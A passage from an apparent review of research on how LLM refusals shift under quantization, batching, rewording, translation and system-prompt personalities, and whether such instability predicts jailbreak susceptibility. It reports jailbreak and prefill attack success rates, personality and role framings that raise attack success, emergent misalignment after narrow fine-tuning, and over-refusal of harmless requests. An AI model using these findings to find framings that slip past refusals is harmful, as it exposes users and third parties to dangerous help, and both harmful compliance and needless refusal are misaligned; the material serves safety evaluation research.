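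On 400 ordinary jailbreak prompts, by contrast, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent, down from 45.0 percent for the original. The changes for the two Qwen models were too small to distinguish from chance. The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent instead of 9.5 percent, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

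To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, Kaya added random errors to the original weights that matched the real rounding errors in size. The average change in compliance across the six random versions of each model was close to zero, but individual versions of Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors moved both models' compliance in the opposite direction, although neither change was statistically significant by itself. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in each quantized file. Random noise can be used to estimate how far a model's behavior might move, but not whether a given file will be safer or less safe than the original.

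### Refusals and jailbreaks after quantization

Other experiments have mostly found that quantization weakens safety, though by very different amounts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, quantized Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with AWQ and attacked them by changing the sampling settings. Quantizing to 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 29.8 to 42.4 percent for Llama-2 and from 9.4 to 17.9 percent for Gemma. Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

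Chen and colleagues report larger increases for methods that also fine-tune the model. Without an attack, the original Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.3 percent of requests. After 4-bit quantization with one such method, QLoRA, the rate was 42.3 percent, even though the fine-tuning used ten harmless examples. Because QLoRA combines rounding with extra training, this result doesn't show how much damage rounding does by itself.

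Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization significantly reduced refusals of plain harmful requests in four of the eight small models and significantly increased them in none. SmolLM2-1.7B changed most, with refusals falling by 18.5 points and 28.1 percent of the requests getting a different label. Refusals fell by 4.7 points on average, as measured by a keyword rule. Harmful compliance rose by an estimated 2.6 points on average, based on a model judge's results corrected with labels from two people. The two figures differ partly because a response can fail to refuse without being harmful, but the keyword rule's errors can also change with quantization if the model starts to word its refusals differently.

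Some experiments find that quantization does little or no damage. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Prasad and Pal in which standard 4-bit quantization had almost no effect on the safety of most models, and the sampling temperature mattered more. Kaya found no effect when Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit version of GGUF, was applied to two models whose behavior the default 4-bit method had changed in the same tests. Results also depend on the benchmark. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), AWQ and another method, QUIK, performed similarly on one set of safety questions, but AWQ lost more safety on a second set. Knowing only that a model is quantized to 4 bits is therefore not enough to predict how safe it will be.

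### Does safety fall before general ability?

Quantization sometimes damages a model's safety before its capability, which is especially dangerous because the model can then pass the capability checks that operators usually run. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested compressed key-value caches in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It measured capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity was only 3 percent worse, but the model complied with 15.2 percent of the harmful requests it had refused with an uncompressed cache.

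Llama-3.1, by contrast, seriously lost ability but kept most of its refusals. With a 3-bit cache, its perplexity rose to 31, while only 1.7 percent of its refusals turned into compliance. Gemma-2-9B kept both its ability and its refusals down to 3 bits, then lost both at 2 bits, where 91.8 percent of its refusals disappeared. Qwen-2.5-7B lost both at 6 bits. Size gave some protection, since Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4 percent of its refusals at 2 bits.

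This can happen with settings that operators use in practice. When Xu and colleagues turned on an 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, Qwen complied with 30.3 percent of the requests it had previously refused. A more precise 8-bit format reduced this to 7.1 percent.

Quantizing the weights gives similarly mixed results. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality score fell by about 2 points at most. Refusals fell most in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. The score measures similarity to reference texts, so the model may have lost abilities that the score doesn't capture. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused less and also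 scored lower on quality, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. In GGUF versions with 5 to 8 bits, the refusal rate measured by a judge changed by less than 3 points.

In these results, safety and ability do not fail in a fixed order. A capability test can miss a serious loss of safety, and a model can become much less capable while still refusing. Smaller losses are easy to miss too. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

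Kadadekar also tried to use instability in the wording of refusals as a warning. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four measures of how a model's refusals change after quantization, including how varied their opening words become. It flagged all ten dangerous versions and placed 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. The best single measure, the number of different openings, flagged nine. The result is promising, but Kadadekar chose the weights and cutoff using the same 45 versions. Leaving out one version at a time gave the same result, but the index could still be tuned on other versions of the same model. The index also requires the quantized model's responses to harmful requests, so it can help a tester decide where to look more closely but can't warn of damage before it happens.

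### How close to the boundary a request must be

Rounding noise moves a probability noticeably only if the model was undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, varied the batches in which four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered ordinary questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. The softmax formula predicts this. If only two tokens are possible, the temperature is 1 and the logit gap moves by a small amount δ, a probability p changes by about

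p(1 − p)δ.

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50 percent moves by 2.5 points, while a probability of 0.1 percent moves by 0.01 points.

Under greedy decoding, a shift of 0.12 in the gap, like the one Yuan and colleagues observed, can flip the first token only if the probability of complying was already between about 47 and 53 percent. Very few requests are that evenly balanced. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16 percent, a batching test on 876 requests, the number Larsen used, would yield one or two real flips. That is too few to rank requests, and ranking models would take a very large test. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could instead estimate the effect of this noise from the token probabilities in a single run, which would also reveal near-ties that didn't flip.

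Quantization can flip requests with somewhat larger margins, but it too appears to flip mainly those with small ones. Kaya summarizes a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that broke at 4 bits were the ones that had been weakest in the original model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found the same in a model that chooses between options instead of writing text. The original margin distinguished flipped items from unflipped ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99, depending on how the model was compressed.

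A deliberate search can find many inputs for which precision decides the outcome. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 7-billion-parameter models for inputs whose safety verdict changed with precision. They found such inputs in 84.0 percent of cases when comparing BF16 with FP16, and in 99.5 percent when comparing 16-bit with 8-bit integers. These are success rates for the search and don't measure how often such inputs occur naturally.

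In Kaya's experiment, 4-bit quantization without the prefill attack changed the verdict on 19 of the 562 requests for Qwen2.5-3B, 19 for Llama-3.2-3B and one for Qwen3-4B. For the same requests with the attack, it changed 101, 104 and 45 verdicts. The attack had apparently pushed many requests close to the boundary, where rounding could change the verdict in either direction. A test that changes only the arithmetic can therefore find plain requests that are already very near the boundary, but it misses most of those that an attack could push across it.

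## Rewording, reformatting and unrelated context

Unlike batching and quantization, the changes in this section alter the text of a request. Long before anyone tested whether small changes to the text affect refusals, researchers found that such changes could greatly affect scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Accuracy and prompt format

Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023 on 53 tasks, each with a few worked examples, and varied only the format of the prompt. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats. The median difference between the best and worst of ten random formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points. The effect persisted in larger models and after instruction training. A good format for one model was often a poor one for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format,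 there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format.

Newer models had the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?", but its average over all 30 was 69.3 percent, so most characters did little harm.

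### Is it the model or the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method counts the answer option with the highest probability as the model's choice, regardless of what the model writes. Another looks for text that matches the expected answer. If a new format leads the model to open with "The correct option is" or to use a synonym, either method can mark a correct answer wrong.

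One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared older scoring methods with a model judge that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On math problems, where the older scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

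This is a strong objection to the earlier figures, since Sclar and colleagues scored answers by option probabilities or exact matching, but it mainly concerns average scores. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. That share ranged from 52 percent on the hardest science benchmark to 88 percent on a set of short factual questions. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling can't explain the other 27 percent, although marking errors may explain some of it. The averages hardly moved because changes in opposite directions canceled out, but a flip rate would count those changes.

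*Brittlebench* supports the view that models really are sensitive, because accuracy still fell when models had to write the letter of their answer. The worst of several word-level edits, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.9 for Claude. These figures use the worst edit of each kind and a single run, so chance inflates them somewhat.

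Paraphrases lowered scores much less, by 0.4 points for Claude and about 1 point or less for most open models, though GPT-5 lost 5.7. *Brittlebench* suggests that a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier to understand than the original because its language is more standard. If so, a safety test that relies on machine paraphrases may underestimate how much a model's behavior varies with the way people write.

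Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the judge's ratings also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, rewording the instructions reduced agreement most when the judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most sensitive task. Hua and colleagues used the same judging instructions for every template, so differences in wording between judging instructions can't explain their result. But two laboratories that word their judging instructions differently could measure different flip rates from the same responses.

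Keyword rules for refusals have the same weakness as exact matching, but the experiments in the rest of this section all used people or model judges.

### One request in five wordings

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a safety benchmark can rely on a single wording of each request. They took 370 requests from two standard collections, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. For each request, they prepared a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixed-language version and a hypothetical version in advance, so that all five models received identical texts. The models answered at temperature 0.

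No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between the original wording and another one showed a statistically significant difference in unsafe answers, and five of those were decreases. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave unsafe answers to 18.9 percent of the original requests but only 6.8 percent of the hypothetical versions. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, from 7.6 to 13.5 percent. Few requests changed in each comparison, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

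The averages hide many changes to individual requests:

| Model | Unsafe in original wording | Unsafe in at least one of five | Safe in original, unsafe in another | Harmless prompts answered in original, refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
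| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

The harmless prompts were 250 safe requests from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. They differ in topic from the harmful requests, so the two kinds of change aren't strictly comparable. Still, rewording made models refuse harmless prompts about as often as it made them answer harmful ones. One would expect this if rewording mostly moves requests at random and many requests lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, on both sides. A high flip rate would then show that the boundary is poorly placed or blurred, but not necessarily that the model leans toward unsafe answers.

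Random variation is unlikely to explain the new failures in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because the noise floor was 0 in 370. Zhou and colleagues did not measure a noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the most new failures. Some of the 13.0 percent could be noise, since Gemini's verdicts as a judge varied between identical runs in Ayyagari's test.

Changes in meaning explain little of the effect. Leaving out the versions that the judge marked as having lost the original intent lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 27.8 to 25.9 percent and doesn't change the totals for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

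Different wordings also tend to fail on the same requests. If each wording had failed independently at its measured rate, between 26 and 58 percent of requests would have failed in at least one wording, depending on the model. The actual range was 12 to 28 percent. Some requests are evidently more likely to be answered in any wording, as the idea of a margin predicts. On average, testing one wording revealed 53 percent of the failures found with all five, and testing three revealed 85 percent. Three of the four new versions came from the same machine-translation tools, so failures might overlap less in a more varied set.

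The riskier models do not look less stable on every measure. DeepSeek-V3 failed most often in the original wording but had fewer new failures than either GPT model. However, the three models with the highest failure rates are also the least stable when measured by the share of requests they refused in some wordings but not in others. That share was 38.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the GPT models.

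### Content and phrasing

Heverin looked more closely at requests that a model had already refused, 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. These included requests for ransomware notes, malware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing). Heverin tested 25 altered versions of each request and labeled the responses by hand.

GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 5.3 percent of the altered versions and GPT-4o with 4.4 percent. But 31.8 percent of the original requests to GPT-4.1, and 27.7 percent of those to GPT-4o, had at least one version out of 25 that got past the refusal. These versions were concentrated in a minority of requests, which had about four each on average. If every version had had the same independent chance of getting past the refusal, about 74 percent of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 67 percent of those to GPT-4o would have had at least one that did.

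The type of content requested mattered most. GPT-4.1 complied with 24.0 percent of the versions of requests for ransomware text, and GPT-4o with 16.0 percent. For keylogger code, the rates were 9.3 and 6.7 percent. Neither model helped with any of the requests that Heverin classed as malware code. Larsen's results on copyrighted text were similarly concentrated in one category. An overall instability score therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests in the test, and two models' scores are comparable only if both models receive the same mix.

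Phrasing had a statistically significant but weaker effect. Heverin measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found values of 0.09 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for GPT-4o. The effect may be larger than these values suggest, because when only about one version in twenty succeeds, a value of 0.08 could mean that one style of phrasing succeeds several times as often as another.

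Heverin describes the changes as preserving the meaning of the request, but most of them are not innocuous perturbations as defined here:

- Giving the model a role, such as researcher or analyst, suggests a legitimate purpose and is a common element of jailbreaks.
- Changing the scope or the amount of detail changes how harmful a full answer would be.
- Adding a limit, such as asking for a non-operational description, can turn the request into one that the model may reasonably answer.
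- Asking for a more abstract or conceptual answer has the same effect.
- Putting the request in hypothetical terms is a debatable case, as noted earlier.

Some of the responses counted as failures may therefore be sensible answers to milder requests. The experiment shows that rephrasing a request can change whether these two models refuse, but not how often this happens when the meaning stays the same.

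### Requests with both good and bad uses

One would expect more instability where the right response is a close call. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about diagnosing a security weakness is an example. The benchmark contains 115 such requests, each in five wordings with the same meaning and ambiguity. A model can help with them as long as it leaves out details that would enable harm.

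Averaged over 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five answers were safe for 53 percent of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21 percent, and the answers were mixed for 25 percent. This is a high flip rate for a group that includes some of the strongest models of early 2026, but sampling probably caused part of it. Fifteen of the models ran at their default temperature, and the experiment did not repeat any one wording to measure how much the answers vary by chance. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a request safely regardless of wording, at least one of its five answers will be unsafe 41 percent of the time.

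Dual-use answers are also hard to judge. When Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with four people, its harm scores for these answers differed from the people's average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. A single person's score differed from the average of the other three by 0.56.

The type of answer may help explain why small changes matter so much. Models sometimes replaced a dual-use request with a safer task and helped with that instead, and the judge rated only 19 percent of these answers unsafe. When they stayed on the requested topic but kept the answer general, 58 percent were unsafe, slightly more than the 52 percent for direct answers. A model that switches between these approaches from one wording to the next will flip between safe and unsafe answers even if it never refuses. For GPT-5.4, the usefulness of the answers varied much less across wordings once the unsafe ones were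 excluded, which suggests that many of these requests lie close to its safety boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safe answers still varied considerably in usefulness.

A flip on a dual-use request is a weaker sign of danger than a flip on a plainly harmful one, because either answer may be close to acceptable. But models flip often on dual-use requests, so these requests can be used to measure instability in a model that almost never flips on plainly harmful ones.

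### The same requests in sixty languages

Some models are already that stable on plain harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful requests into templates by replacing the words that made them harmful with blanks. They translated the templates, filled the blanks in each language, and tested open models in 60 languages with greedy decoding. They also filled the same templates with harmless words to measure over-refusal.

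| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo looked perfectly safe in English, so an English-only test would have missed its weakness in translation. Llama was more vulnerable in English than in translation. The translated requests also fill in the blanks with different words, such as the name of another illegal substance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

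Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B gave so few unsafe answers that fewer than 1 percent of the translated requests could have had a different outcome from their English originals. Translation is therefore not useful for ranking these two models, and an instability test would need a great many requests to detect any difference in their failures. The models differ far more in how often they refused harmless requests, with one refusing 3.5 percent and the other 31.8 percent. People who checked a sample agreed with only 65 percent of the harmless labels, so some of these refusals may have been justified, but that can hardly explain the gap.

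Neuwinger and colleagues also paraphrased each template twice. On the 200 direct requests, the paraphrases didn't generally make failures more likely. On a second set of 500 prompts, many of them built around adversarial stories, the paraphrases increased failures in all seven models tested, by up to 3.7 points. They suggest that paraphrasing a direct request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing an adversarial prompt can change the framing that the attack relies on. Similarly, quantization in Kaya's experiment changed many more verdicts when an attack was present.

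The words in the blanks also mattered. Between 60 and 100 percent of unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some words but not with others, and testing only one set of words would have missed about half of the templates that could fail. Changing the substance or the target can change how harmful a request is, so these changes don't count as harmless. Still, the results are a reason to test several specific versions of a request before concluding that a model reliably refuses it.

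A model that was stable across languages could still be vulnerable to attack. A newer 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus gave unsafe answers to 1.8 percent of translated requests that mentioned local people, places or events. The rate was 24.6 percent when the researchers put requests of this kind inside known jailbreak templates. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.1 percent in both cases.

### Random tokens and a misaligned model

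Unrelated text can also change the answers of a model that has learned bad behavior. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and the model then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested four such models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They made 200 versions of each of eight ordinary questions by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. They sampled 30 answers to every version, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

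The average score varied greatly with the added tokens. The spread, averaged over the eight questions, ranged from 51.5 points for a Qwen2.5 model trained on medical advice to 74.1 points for a Gemma 3 model trained on insecure code. Some of this is sampling noise. If every answer scored either 0 or 100 with equal probability, the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would differ by about 50 points by chance. Real answers probably vary less than that, but determining how much of the spread the tokens caused would require a noise floor, measured by repeating the unaltered questions.

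The best evidence that the effect is real is that Li and colleagues could partly predict it from the original model's activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. They had already found that a fine-tuned model gives more harmful answers to prompts whose activations lie close to those of its training data. Across different prompts, distance from the training data had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness score. But for versions of the same question, this distance predicted almost nothing. A direction that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment was predictive for one model but not for another.

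A direction fitted for this purpose did better. Li and colleagues took 822 other prompts and used linear regression to find the direction v in the original model's activations that best predicted the fine-tuned model's scores. For a prompt with activations x, and training data with average activations μ, the prediction is

(x − μ) · v.

In the three models they tested this way, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. They sorted the versions into 20 groups by predicted score and compared group averages, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

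Even if a margin measured as a single distance ranks different requests well, it may fail to rank versions of the same request, because small changes can move the activations in directions that the distance doesn't capture. The fitted direction ranks these versions better, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores on hundreds of prompts. It can help a tester find the worst wordings for a model already known to be misaligned, but it can't give the first warning of misalignment.

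## Does instability show which models are easier to jailbreak?

To find out whether models that flip more often are also easier to jailbreak, researchers would have to measure the instability of many models on plain requests, attack the same models, and compare the two rankings. No published study appears to have done this with rewording or repeated sampling. A few experiments come close, and one, on batching, reports a very high correlation that readers could easily mistake for an answer.

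### A correlation of 0.909

Kadadekar pooled 127,224 scored answers from 15 models, generated with greedy decoding at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The models were small, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. For each model, Kadadekar measured how often batching changed the text of an answer and how often it changed the safety label. The label changed in 0 to 2.39 percent of cases, depending on the model. Across models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.909, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 0.97. It stayed between 0.79 and 0.93 when any one model was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single outlier.

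The type of alignment training had no detectable effect on flip rates. Kadadekar sorted the models into four groups by how their developers had trained them, and the groups' average flip rates were within 0.28 percentage points of each other (p = 0.942). But with 15 models in four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the type of training would have had to explain about half of the variance in flip rates for the effect to be statistically significant.

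As mentioned earlier, part of this correlation is built in, because a label can change only where the text has changed. A model's flip rate f is a product,

f = c × s,

where c is the share of answers whose text changed and s is the share of those changes that also changed the label. If s were the same for every model, the correlation between c and f would be exactly 1, however well or badly the models resisted attack. It can be high even if s varies at random. Suppose that across models the standard deviation of c equals its mean, the standard deviation of s is 30 percent of its mean, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between c and f is then 0.92. It would be more informative to know whether s is higher in models with a high c, since that would mean that their refusals were especially fragile.

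The labels came from pattern matching, which makes this problem worse. Most of the apparent flips in Kadadekar's smaller batching experiment were scoring errors. These errors occur where the text changes, so they raise the correlation. Kadadekar did not check the 15 models' flips by hand.

Kadadekar also counted label changes between batch sizes rather than successful jailbreaks. Some of the prompts were written in the style of jailbreaks, while others were direct harmful requests or questions about social bias. A model that answered every jailbreak at every batch size would have a flip rate of zero, so the result isn't evidence that models with high flip rates are easier to attack. It is still useful to an operator of small models. Comparing two texts doesn't require a judge, so the operator can easily find the models whose refusals need checking under batching.

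### Predicting attack success from average behavior

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured attack success across 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the models 2,622 prompts from the MultiBreak benchmark. Each prompt was the last message of a multi-turn jailbreak, sent without the earlier messages. They wanted to know whether a tester could estimate a new model's attack success rate from a handful of its answers by finding other models that behave similarly.

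The tester sends the same m prompts, called probes, to every model and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. If x_ik is the average embedding of model i's answers to probe k, the distance between models i and j is

d(i, j) = √[(1/m) Σ_k ‖x_ik − x_jk‖²].

The method then places the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as closely as possible. It predicts the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of nearby models.

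Helm and colleagues tested this on the 79 models with complete data. They repeatedly treated 50 models as known and the other 29 as new, and tried to identify the quarter of models most vulnerable to attack. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that are in the most vulnerable quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.25.

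With 50 probes, the combined method scored 0.94, but most of that score comes from measuring the share of the probes that succeeded as attacks on the new model. The method takes a weighted average of this observed share and the prediction from similar models, with 84 percent of the weight on the observed share. The prediction from similar models scored 0.87 alone, and adding it to the observed share reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

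Predictions from similar models are more helpful when there are few probes, because a small number of probes gives only a very rough estimate. Five probes, for example, can only give an attack success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. With five probes, the prediction from similar models scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting successes. Combining the two reduced the average error by about 5 points.

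One category contained prompts that GPT-4o had labeled as non-harmful, and answers to 70 of these predicted success rates for the other categories about as well as answers to a typical harmful category did. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method detects a general pattern of behavior rather than a weakness on one topic, and that testers may not need to send harmful prompts at all. This is encouraging for early warning because it means a model's ordinary answers can contain information about how it responds to attacks. However, the harmless prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark, so they may resemble attacks in style, and questions from ordinary users might work less well.

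None of this measures instability. Each of the 82 models gave one response to each of the 2,622 prompts, about 215,000 in total, and a single response can't show how much a model's answers vary. Even with repeated responses, the method would use only their average. A model that always gave a cautious partial answer could end up at the same point as one that alternated between refusing and fully complying.

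The method is therefore an alternative to an instability score. If a tester can learn how vulnerable a model is from one answer to each of 50 prompts, repeating every prompt many times is useful only if it adds information. Helm and colleagues expect that a richer summary of each model's responses could improve the predictions, and the spread of the responses is an obvious candidate. Testing this with 50 prompts, each sent five times to the same 79 models, would take only 19,750 responses.

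Helm and colleagues' main results rely on a keyword rule, which counts an answer as a successful attack if it is at least ten characters long and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. Such rules can give very inaccurate success rates. For attacks in languages with little training data, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0 percent with keywords and 2.7 percent with a model judge. The ranking of models seems more reliable. When Helm and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers to 493 of the prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.87 between its success rates and those from the keyword rule.

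### Perfect refusals and very different vulnerabilities

A flip rate on plain requests can miss large differences between models. In their experiment with system prompts, Park and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to seven open models under greedy decoding, first in the default setup and then with each of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of these plain requests succeeded against any model in any of the six conditions. They then built jailbreaks against each model in its default setup and reused the same attack text with the personalities. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded by default, followed by the range across the five personalities.

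| Model | Rewriting by a second model | Search using token probabilities | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4 (0–8) | 2 (10–58) | 16 (16–18) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 (0–14) | 14 (6–38) | 0 (0–10) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 (4–6) | 88 (72–84) | 0 (0–0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 (2–12) | 90 (38–86) | 54 (2–58) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 (12–18) | 92 (90–96) | 86 (76–90) |
| Mistral-7B | 16 (12–26) | 98 (92–100) | 8 (8–20) |
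| Vicuna-7B | 36 (26–40) | 96 (94–98) | 82 (82–86) |

On plain requests, all seven models had a flip rate of zero between refusing and complying. Yet the search using token probabilities jailbroke Llama-2-7B on 2 percent of requests and Mistral-7B on 98 percent. Because the flip rate was the same for every model, it couldn't have predicted this difference.

A finer measure might have done better. Park and colleagues took one greedy answer per condition and counted an attack as successful only if their judge rated the response 10 out of 10, so partial help counted as a failed attack. Llama-3.1-8B, which never failed in this test, flipped on more than a quarter of Larsen's requests when sampled twenty times with partial help as a separate label. Park and colleagues' result therefore counts against quick instability tests that look only for full compliance in a single answer per condition.

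The table also shows that a model's vulnerability depends on which search is used. Mistral-7B was the easiest model to jailbreak with one search and among the harder ones with the other. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two searches' default success rates is only 0.41, so an instability score that perfectly predicted the ranking under one search would predict the ranking under the other poorly.

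Changing the personality could help or hurt the attacker. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. The jump from 2 to 58 percent for Llama-2-7B came with the conscientious personality, while an agreeable personality lowered the success rate of evolutionary search against Llama-3.1-8B from 54 to 2 percent. The increase for Llama-2-7B depends on the requests, since the same kind of attack never succeeded against this model on two other request sets, with or without a personality. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, and these could raise the success rate too. It rose to 10 percent when Llama-2-7B acted as an executive assistant and to 86 percent when it acted as a creative writing coach.

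Even replacing a word in the system prompt with a synonym could change how often an attack succeeded. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality description and tested them on Llama-2-13B. For an agreeable personality, the attack succeeded on 6 percent of requests with the original description and on an average of 18.4 percent with the paraphrases.

System prompts had a similarly large effect in another of Helm and colleagues' experiments, where attack success against Gemma-3-4B ranged from 22.1 to 79.6 percent across 100 system prompts. A ranking of models tested without system prompts may therefore be of little use to a company that deploys one with its own instructions. The company would need to measure both instability and attack success using its own system prompt.

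Park and colleagues propose measuring a model's stability under attack as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the attack's success rates across the six conditions. Under the search using token probabilities, this score separates Llama-3-8B (0.88) from Llama-3.1-8B (0.62), which had similar default success rates. But Vicuna-7B gets the best score (0.98) because that attack nearly always works on it, and success rates close to 0 or 100 percent have little room to vary. Across the seven models, the score has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the default success rate. The models that looked most stable were generally the easiest to jailbreak, so a tester who compared only the stability scores would pick the wrong model.

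The model's activations were more informative. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-2-13B at the end of the attack prompt, just before the model began to answer. It distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of about 0.97. Since each request appeared under all six conditions, the test examples may have closely resembled the training ones. On the role descriptions from users, which the classifier had not seen, the AUROC was 0.89. As with the logit margins described earlier, the tester needs the attack text to make this measurement.

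### Other experiments that come close

Two papers compare attack success with entropy, and they report opposite results. *Safety Instincts* (2025) measures entropy as how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It reports that, in 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models, refusals had consistently lower entropy than harmful answers. This makes sense because refusals tend to use the same few phrases. But it means average entropy can mislead when comparing models, since a model that refuses more often will have lower entropy on average, and so look more stable, even if its refusals are no harder to break.

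*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tested systems that generate several candidate answers and choose among them. Within each of four models, attacks tended to succeed more often when entropy was lower, with correlations ranging from −0.61 for Gemma3-27B to −0.84 for Qwen3-8B. This is the opposite of what we would expect if variable output were a sign of weakness. Because the correlations are within models, they don't show whether models with more varied output are safer than others.

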